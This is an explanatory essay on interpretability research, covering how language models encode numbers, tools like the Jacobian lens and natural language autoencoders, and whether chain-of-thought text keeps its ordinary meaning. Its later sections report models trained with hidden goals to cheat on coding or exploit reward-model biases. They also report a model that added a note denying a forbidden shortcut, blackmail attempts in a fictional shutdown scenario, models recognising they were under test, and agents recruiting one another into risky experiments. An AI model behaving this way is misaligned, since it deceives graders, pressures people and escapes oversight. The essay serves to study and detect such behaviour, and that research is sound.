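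Levy and Geva's tests can't distinguish between the two codes. If a probe rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, the numbers from 40 to 49 lie between 127.8° and 160.2°. These angles are all closer to 144°, the position of the digit 4, than to the position of any other digit, so the probe would read the tens digit correctly from either code. Moving halfway round either circle changes the tens digit by 5, so the intervention also has the same expected result for both codes.

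Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test that does bear on the difference. They fitted a circle with period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, 23 and so on fell. These were roughly where they would be on a continuous circle. This favours their account for GPT-J, the only model for which they report the test.

The helix also does not capture everything about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared it with a summary of the real activations along their nine directions of greatest variation. The helix did better for addition but worse for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving simple equations. GPT-J's activations also changed abruptly at 100, so a reading that works for two-digit numbers may not extend to three-digit ones.

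### A code for rough size

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number, so that equal steps along a direction would represent equal ratios between numbers. In artificial questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, half of the probes' estimates for Mistral-7B were within 2.3% of the true number. In scientific papers, half were within about 19%.

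On the artificial questions, the probe explained more than 99.8% of the variation in the logarithms. This is less impressive than it seems, because the numbers had between two and nine digits, and the number of digits alone explains most of the variation. If all numbers of a given length were equally likely, someone who knew only the length could explain about 99% of it. But half of their estimates would be off by nearly 60% or more, so the probe had clearly found more than the length.

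| | Levy and Geva | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Yuchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Seven models with 7–8 billion parameters |
| Main numbers tested | Up to 2,000 | 0 to 99 | Two to nine digits |
| Main task | Reading a number | Adding two numbers | Comparing two numbers |
| Proposed code | A circle for each digit | A line and four circles | A line for the logarithm |

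Levy and Geva present their digit code as an alternative to a code for a number's value, so their account seems to conflict with the one from Yuchi and colleagues. A difference in the precision they needed explains this better than a difference in models, because both groups studied a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. An estimate within 2.3% of 500 could be off by 11, which is close enough to judge the number's size but not to find its last digit. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the probes' estimates was no better than guessing which was larger.

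Kantamneni and Tegmark illustrate how precise a linear code would have to be for arithmetic. They fitted a straight line that explained 99.7% of the variation in GPT-J's activations, then added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method got fewer than 20% of the sums right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

The activations probably contain both a rough code for size and a more exact code based on digits. Levy and Geva accept that the digit code may not be the only one. It's less clear when the models use the size code, since Yuchi and colleagues didn't change any activations while a model was answering. Another kind of probe correctly identified the larger of two numbers over 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, so they don't seem to fully use the information the probes found.

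Someone who looked only for a number's size would miss that the activations also encode its digits. Levy and Geva noticed this from the models' mistakes, which a researcher can study without seeing any activations. They then tried many bases, without assuming base 10 in advance, and base 10 stood out. But they could run these tests only because they knew which number each activation came from.

### One unit in several datasets

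An inspector can also misread a representation by looking at too narrow a range of text. In an early example from 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a unit in a language model that seemed to encode different concepts in different datasets.

Suppose a unit responds to any two-digit number. In a collection of recipes, the passages that activate it most might all give cooking times, while in football reports they might all give players' ages. Someone who had only the recipes could reasonably label it a unit for cooking times, and more recipes would seem to confirm the label.

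She doesn't know how the unit responds to other kinds of text. The football reports would show her that "cooking time" is wrong even if she had no better label. If the label fit two datasets, that would be weaker evidence, since it might not fit a third.

Later work on numbers found a similar problem with directions in activation space. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary numerals and tested it on scientific notation, it explained only 56% of the variation in size. A probe trained on scientific notation explained only 34% when tested on ordinary numerals. A probe trained on both notations worked well for both, so one direction did represent size in either notation, but training on a single notation had not produced a probe that used it.

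Levy and Geva's probes did better on a comparable test. Although trained only on numerals, the probes correctly read about 69% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty" at the best layer.

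## Tools that describe a network's internal states in words

Levy and Geva's probes found digits because the researchers had trained them to. Newer tools describe an activation in English without anyone proposing a property in advance. An inspector can use one without knowing the network's semantic rule, but the tool has to get that rule from somewhere. The source of the rule affects what mistakes the tool makes and whether the inspector could notice them.

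### Reading an activation with the model's own vocabulary

The last layer of a language model is the easiest to read because the model compares it directly with a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, as in Roeder, Metz and Kingma's theorem. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same vectors to earlier layers. This works if all the layers use the same code, which is roughly true near the end of the network but not further back. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for the difference. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, build and use it as follows:

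1. They run the model on a text and record one layer's activation at each token.
2. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in that activation would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. The results form a square table called a Jacobian matrix.
3. They average these matrices over the tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives a single matrix **J** for the layer.
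4. To read a new activation **h**, they multiply it by **J**, rescale the result as the model would, and apply the model's own output vectors, which form the matrix **W**<sub>U</sub>.

In symbols,

lens(**h**) = softmax(**W**<sub>U</sub> norm(**Jh**)).

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the inspector reads the top of the list. (In most of the published results, step 2 stops at the last layer but one, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

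Suppose an early layer represents "spider" as (2, 0), while the final layer would represent it as (0, 2). The output vectors are (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "ant". The logit lens would wrongly score "ant" at 2 and "spider" at 0. If **J** swaps the two numbers, the Jacobian lens scores "spider" at 2 and "ant" at 0. Without the rescaling, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%.

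Averaging the Jacobian over texts matters because a Jacobian from one text would mix the activation's general effect on what the model is likely to say with its effect in that particular text.

The Jacobian lens gets its semantic rule from the network itself. Later layers consume an earlier layer's activation, and **J** is a simplified copy of what they do with it. This gives the inspector some information about the wiring that she otherwise lacks. The lens uses no second model whose own knowledge could affect the list of words, although the inspector still has to interpret that list.

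### Swapping a spider for an ant

If the lens has mislabelled a direction, changing the activation along it shouldn't have the effect you would expect from the label. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, leaving the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

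In 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

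A model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. Swapping the direction for "France" for the one for "China" changed a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and number words, the intended answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked least often for number words. The model may represent small numbers along directions that don't match the words for them, as the circular codes described earlier suggest.

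On six sets of prompts where the researchers knew which intermediate step the model should compute, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. On a question whose answer was "red", for example, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output, gave "red" almost throughout, and the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" in the earlier layers.

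### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. It can show a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, only as "prompt" and "injection", and the inspector has to put them together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates the three. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

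There is also more than one way to break an activation down into words, because the vocabulary has more directions than an activation has numbers. If "dog" were (1, 0), "young" were (0, 1) and "puppy" were (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could be either "puppy" or "young" plus "dog". The researchers look for combinations of only a few words, usually no more than 25. Their assumption that a few words are enough seems sensible, but it doesn't come from the activation.

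A model can use information without being disposed to mention it, which is the most serious limit for someone looking for unsafe processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the lens showed no numbers while the model broke lines of text at about the right width. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked a question that required the model to count the characters.

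The lens can also express only a small part of an activation, accounting for 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept. Yet swapping that part brought the intended word into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping everything else. So the lens captures much of what determines the model's reports. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer appears in the lens.

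### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write longer descriptions of activations. Their tool, also from Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the activation.

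If *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise

*L* = E[‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²],

where E means the average over many activations and descriptions, and ‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖ is the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The researchers report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − *L*/E[‖**h** − **h̄**‖²],

where **h̄** is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

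Training has two stages. An untrained copy writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input, so the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave scores of 0.3–0.4. In the second stage, they rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor and continued to train the reconstructor, which raised the scores to 0.6–0.8.

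The verbaliser therefore gets its semantic rule from what it learned as a copy of the target model, from Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would represent, and from practice with the reconstructor. On five tests where the researchers expected an activation to contain particular information, the descriptions improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

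A score of 0.7 means 30% of the variation is missing. Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that a part of an activation much smaller than that can control what a model reports. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the description includes the part an inspector cares about.

### Whether the descriptions mean what they seem to mean

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the words have their ordinary meanings. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "hot" and "cold" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The rebuilt activations and the score would be the same. This is true of any reversible recoding of the descriptions. It resembles Putnam's shuffled reference, except that two models trained together could actually learn a shuffled code.

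When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first stage of training in early experiments, some verbalisers began to write garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose. The first stage steers the models towards ordinary English at the start, and a penalty helps keep the verbaliser close to it.

The researchers tested the finished autoencoders for hidden codes by changing the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly. If the descriptions had contained a code that depended on exact wording or order, the scores should have fallen much more. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced the scores substantially, but this also removed information.

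A code that swaps "hot" and "cold" might survive paraphrase and translation, so these tests can't rule out every code. A better test is to change a description's meaning and see what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which the model hadn't yet written. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They pushed the model's activation along the difference between the two. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

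This might show only that putting "mouse" into a description makes a model more likely to write "mouse". In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit. The edit named no particular number, so this result fits better with the words having their ordinary meanings. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it on the public version of the model.

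These results are reasonable evidence that the words roughly keep their meanings in the autoencoders tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think much more training would probably produce a hidden code.

### False statements in the descriptions

A description in ordinary English can still be wrong. One description of the carrot poem quoted an introductory line that wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

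Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the texts. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also right more often than those that appeared once. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

The reconstructor is only weakly useful for finding these mistakes. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were noisy. False claims also mattered more when they were related to the text, perhaps because even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle indicates that the text is about Korean history.

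An inspector can detect these errors by checking the text the model read, but she has no comparable way to check a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone. Looking for repeated themes may help with such claims too, but the evidence for doing so comes from claims about texts.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

A describing model can also output true information that it didn't get from the activation. If an activation contains the name of a country, the describing model might supply the country's currency from its own training. We then couldn't tell from the answer whether the target model had represented the currency.

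*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two earlier tools, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Both give a describing model an activation along with a question or an unfinished sentence. Patchscopes needs no training when the describer is a copy of the target, while LIT trains the describer to answer questions about activations. The researchers asked about facts such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. For comparison, they gave the same questions to a model that saw the original text but no activations.

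With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and a model given only the text both averaged 64% correct. With Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61% and the text-only model scored 68%. Patchscopes did worse with both models. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a tool has extracted anything that isn't already in the text.

The researchers also trained target models on biographies of invented people, so that a describer couldn't already know the answers. When a person's details fitted stereotypes about their name, LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the details were also invented, neither tool got any of them right, although the target models had learned them.

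They then reversed the roles, so the describer had learned about the invented people and the target hadn't. A faithful description of the target should have contained none of the details. But LIT gave the "right" details 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes gave them 24–50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the describer could only have learned the details from its own training.

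Millicent Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, whose reconstructor may make the verbaliser less likely to add facts that the activation doesn't contain. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbaliser could still infer such facts. They also say that a model given the whole text would probably do well on all five of their tests of known information, so those tests can't show whether the verbaliser is reading facts from the activation or inferring them.

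### Whether a model describes itself best

A describer that has little in common with the target would be less familiar with the target's code, though we might still prefer one if a describer's own knowledge can mislead. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe directions inside Llama 3.1 8B. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder and already had labels, which the researchers used as the correct answers.

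They tested the describers on directions left out of training and on ordinary activations, a type of input the describers hadn't been trained on. For the activations, they measured how well another language model could predict from the description where in a text the activation's direction would be strong.

| Describer | Agreement with existing labels (out of 100) | Score on ordinary activations (out of 100) |
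|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internal states. Their results show that familiarity with the code matters more than size, because the 70-billion-parameter model was much worse than the target model at describing ordinary activations. But the target model had no clear advantage over its closest relatives, so the advantage seems to come from having a similar code, which another model can have too.

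The labels are also only as reliable as the automatic methods that produced them. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, such labels often scored about as well for networks with random weights as for trained ones.

Together, the two studies suggest that an inspector will have problems using either an unrelated model or a close relative to describe the target's internal states. Unrelated models read the code badly. When Millicent Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, it got none of the currency questions right, while Llama got 79% right when describing its own. A close relative has learned many of the same facts as the target, so its guesses will often match what the target represents, and a test could count them as successful readings.

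### Finding secrets that researchers have planted

To check descriptions of hidden states more directly, researchers sometimes train a model to have a secret goal or a harmful habit, then test whether a tool can reveal it.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a program to check credit-card numbers, and made its reply begin with "I". At that word, the lens often listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". It listed essentially none of them for a similar model that didn't cheat.

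This shows that the lens can detect a difference that isn't visible in the request. It's less clear that the words reveal an intention to deceive. They were already common after the researchers had trained the model on documents about cheating, before it had practised any, so the lens might partly be detecting what the model had read about.

In a second test, the model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score AI systems' answers during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because it had read that reward models preferred this. The lens repeatedly included "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words when the model began to reply, even to an arithmetic question. Neither word appeared for a model without the secret goal. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't might have overlooked them among more common entries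 such as "assistant" and "chat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had the same secret goal. They asked an AI agent to find out why the model behaved oddly, and gave it different sets of tools. The agent could find the cause with a natural language autoencoder and conversations with the model, even when it couldn't search the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The natural language autoencoder helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to their common cause, but did little to help it find more of them.

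The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the secret, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study that described the flaws. Its descriptions sometimes included the name of the university where the study supposedly took place. Such details are useful in an audit because the model being audited has the same knowledge. But they don't show that the activation being examined contained that information, which is the problem Millicent Li and colleagues identified. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included particular habits but not the idea that connected them.

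### Audits of Claude models

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of an ordinary production model should find. Anthropic used both tools to investigate its own models, in several cases before releasing them, and its researchers looked for other evidence to support the tools' descriptions.

| Model and behaviour | What the tool suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered an English request in Russian | The model represented the user as a native Russian speaker | Training data contained translated requests with untranslated answers |
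| Opus 4.6 reported 491 when a calculator tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 | A separate method traced the answer to a calculation made while reading the question |
| Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden programming shortcut and added a note denying it | The note was meant to mislead a grader | The even-number experiment on Opus 4.6 involved similar attention to rewards |
| Sonnet 4.5 refused to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario | The model represented the scenario as fake | Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" changed its behaviour |

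The Russian case is the most convincing because the description led the researchers to faulty training data, which they could examine without the autoencoder. The evidence about Mythos Preview is much weaker because an experiment on another model can't establish what Mythos Preview's activations meant.

In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The Jacobian lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "fake". These words seem apt, but the connection is easy to see to anyone who already knows the story. The researchers got better evidence by removing the directions for about 30 words related to testing and fiction. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test then fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before, but in most runs it still refused, often on ethical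 grounds.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked more widely for signs that Opus 4.6 represented itself as being in a test. They examined descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. In seven of those sets, the model never wrote that it was in a test. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

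A description might mention a test only because the text looks like one. Some of the descriptions named the published set of questions, which a verbaliser could recognise from its own training. The researchers therefore pushed Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from those produced by a prompt stating that the model was being tested. As expected, the descriptions mentioned testing more often in the first case and less often in the second. This shows that the descriptions depend on something inside the model as well as on the prompt. It does not show how strongly the model represents that it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the results only for comparisons.

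In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it was in a test in more responses than their method flagged. A sample of fifty random tokens from a long response can easily miss a short passage like this, but an inspector would have found it by reading the response.

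## Whether text written by models keeps its ordinary meaning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final response like the one in the blackmail scenario. This reasoning is usually in English, so it seems to be the most readable of a model's representations.

But the model uses this text too. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chain of thought carries information from one step of the calculation to the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", which carry this information, from "reasoning text", which is what a person gets by reading the same tokens as English. The information the tokens carry for the model need not match their meaning in English.

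Someone reading a model's chain of thought needs to know whether the words have their ordinary meaning and whether they report what led to the answer. Suppose a model writes out correct algebra and answers B, but chose B because the prompt hinted at it. The words would have their ordinary meaning, but they wouldn't faithfully report why the model chose B. Another model might write "marinade" whenever it was about to check its work, which would be a faithful report in a code that readers don't know.

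Evidence about whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer can easily be mistaken for evidence about whether the words keep their ordinary meanings. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Weiyan Shi and co-authors could remove half of a model's reasoning with little effect on its performance. This suggests that much of the text didn't drive the answer, but the words may still have had their usual meanings.

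### Solving one maze while describing another

Natural language is hard to check mechanically, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used reasoning in a formal notation. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training data included a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of steps from the start and distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A square 3 steps from the start, and 4 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has a total of 3 + 6 = 9. Each line records A\* adding a square to the list or finishing with one, so a program can check every line against the maze.

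The researchers then made a second set of training data by swapping the traces between problems. Each maze kept its own correct path, but the trace before the path described a search through a different maze. They trained some models on the correct traces, some on the swapped ones, and one on paths alone.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths alone | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
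| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Same kind | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| With loops | Open caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as the others. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace might work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person could interpret the trace.

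Read literally, these traces described searches through the wrong maze. A reader could discover this by comparing a trace with the maze in the problem, because the search usually started from the wrong square or ran into a wall. The notation still kept its ordinary meaning, so the traces were not written in a private code.

Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid traces before a correct path. In about 8% of its responses, the model trained on mazes without loops wrote a trace that followed the rules of A\* but then gave a different path from the one the trace led to. Those traces had their ordinary meaning but didn't determine the answer.

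Deployed reasoning models usually get further training by reinforcement learning, often with a reward that depends only on the final answer. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models this way, the model that had first been trained on correct traces of mazes with loops improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on such mazes. But the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This result may matter more for deployed models than the result with swapped traces, because it doesn't require corrupted data.

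### When the meaning of a trace matters

A model already trained on human text behaves differently. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model, on A\* traces written in English. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped ones and 78.2% after training on paths alone, so the swapped traces gave no benefit over paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues say their findings can generalise to pretrained models, partly because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original Qwen model. But training on paths alone produced about the same improvement, so this comparison doesn't show that irrelevant traces help.

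Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found further evidence that meaning matters. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations, then tested the models on longer problems. Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity and calculates it from earlier ones.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
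|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the swapped traces were almost useless on the longer problems. The 82% on the first test came mainly from short problems, which models could solve with no trace.

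The last row shows that a trace can be useful without being readable. For that model, the researchers shuffled together all the tokens from the opening sentences. The model learned to write similar jumbles, and none of its traces passed the checks, but it was as accurate as the model with clean traces. The jumble still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact. When they shuffled the first 30% of sentences, accuracy on 15-operation problems fell to 74.9%, still three times the accuracy with no trace.

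Harder problems also made the clean model's traces less trustworthy. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% at 23 operations. About half of those invalid traces contained no error that a reader could find without looking at the problem. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a step can add the wrong one and still get the right sum.

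These small models show that a correct answer and a tidy chain of thought don't guarantee that the reasoning is about the problem. They don't show how often this happens in deployed models, which are first trained on a huge amount of human text. From that text, a model learns to continue sentences in ways that fit the usual uses of words such as "wall" and "therefore". This favors keeping those uses when the model later reasons in its own sentences, because its weights already respond to them and further training would have to replace something that works.

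### Strange words in a deployed model's reasoning

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 contained ordinary English words such as "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" in odd places, and sometimes strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

Readers have proposed translations of words in model-written text. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, a popular essay, reports that "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage. These translations seem apt, but the soft cheek also seemed an apt explanation of the sign for "girl". A translation would be more convincing if it let people predict what the model did next in new cases.

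Apollo and OpenAI found that the words appeared at different frequencies in different test environments. This suggests that the model didn't insert them purely at random, but it doesn't show what they meant. The words seemed to fit the context in some passages but not in others, and the same word could seem to mean different things. So the researchers could establish that the usage was unusual, but not that each word had a stable meaning or that the model needed it.

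One possibility is that reinforcement learning first made the odd words common by accident, and the model then began to use some of them. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about chains of thought, doubts that o3 had found a more efficient language, because an efficient language probably wouldn't repeat a word several times in a row. The commenter thinks o3's writing drifted because nothing discouraged it. That explanation seems plausible for the repetitions, but less so for a phrase like "watchers might check", where the odd word fills an ordinary place in a sentence.

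Researchers can test whether such text matters by removing it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of reasoning considerably reduced models' performance. This suggests that the models used the text, but doesn't show what it meant. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, however, describes models that wrote the same strange tokens in different responses and even in different training runs. Their traces usually also contained a little readable reasoning that was enough to solve the problem, which suggests that the strange text wasn't a code for the reasoning needed to solve it.

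OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes Apollo's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. But a Chinese word in an English sentence may still mean exactly what it usually means in Chinese, as it can when a bilingual person mixes the two languages.

### Does reinforcement learning make drift inevitable?

Sullivan and Koller argue that it does, at least for models that get the best possible results. They define language drift as

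LD(π) = E<sub>*x*</sub>[*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*(·|*x*) ‖ π(·|*x*))],

where *P* gives the probability that a person would write a particular chain of thought and answer to the prompt *x*, and π gives the model's probability. The quantity *D*<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it becomes large when the model gives very low probability to things people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, because nothing in the reward depends on the wording of the reasoning. Supervised training on a fixed set of examples does impose a limit. They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can expect.

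The second theorem sounds like bad news for anyone who wants readable reasoning, but the definition makes it weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do, with the same probabilities. After any such reasoning, people give the right answer 90% of the time and one wrong answer 10% of the time, while the model gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Its drift is then

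0.9 ln(0.9/(1 − ε)) + 0.1 ln(0.1/ε).

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 0.37. If ε is one in a million, it is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. So the model drifts further as it becomes more accurate, even though the text of its reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers, but still count it as language drift. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that combined human reasoning with correct answers would have to interpret the reasoning differently. That may be true in some cases, but the model could also be ignoring the reasoning.

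Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using either supervised examples or reinforcement learning. To test how readable the models' reasoning was, they had other models guess the final answer from part of it, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even when the two versions were similarly accurate. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so Sullivan and Koller think text drifts from its ordinary meaning when a model has to discover something new.

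The hypothesis is sensible, but results from three models and one set of problems are weak evidence about frontier systems. The test also partly measures how early the answer becomes obvious. A trace with the key calculation at the end would score badly even if every word had its ordinary meaning.

A change in meaning can be hard to recognise. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a model trained by reinforcement learning confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They treat this as a change in what the model's terms refer to, but the model might equally have used the words with their ordinary meanings and made a mistake.

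### Rewording and reading

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses a more direct test of whether a model depends on odd wording. After every step or few steps, a second system rewrites the reasoning so that its meaning is clear to people, and the model continues from the new version. If the model's performance and behaviour stay about the same, it probably didn't depend on an illegible code. If they change, the result is ambiguous, since ordinary rewording can moderately reduce performance, for example by removing words that express doubt. The test also can't rule out every code, because the model could attach a second, secret interpretation to the ideas themselves. That interpretation would survive paraphrase, much as a code that swapped "hot" and "cold" might survive in descriptions of activations.

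People have learned a great deal by reading models' reasoning as ordinary English. Puduppully and colleagues describe an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a large group of interacting agents. METR's researchers read the agents' raw reasoning and reported that the agents coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments. One agent's reasoning included a passage about whether to sacrifice its own success for the group. Investigators can check a claim about coordination against the messages agents sent and the actions they took. They have much less evidence for checking the passage about sacrifice, so they should be more cautious about reading it literally.

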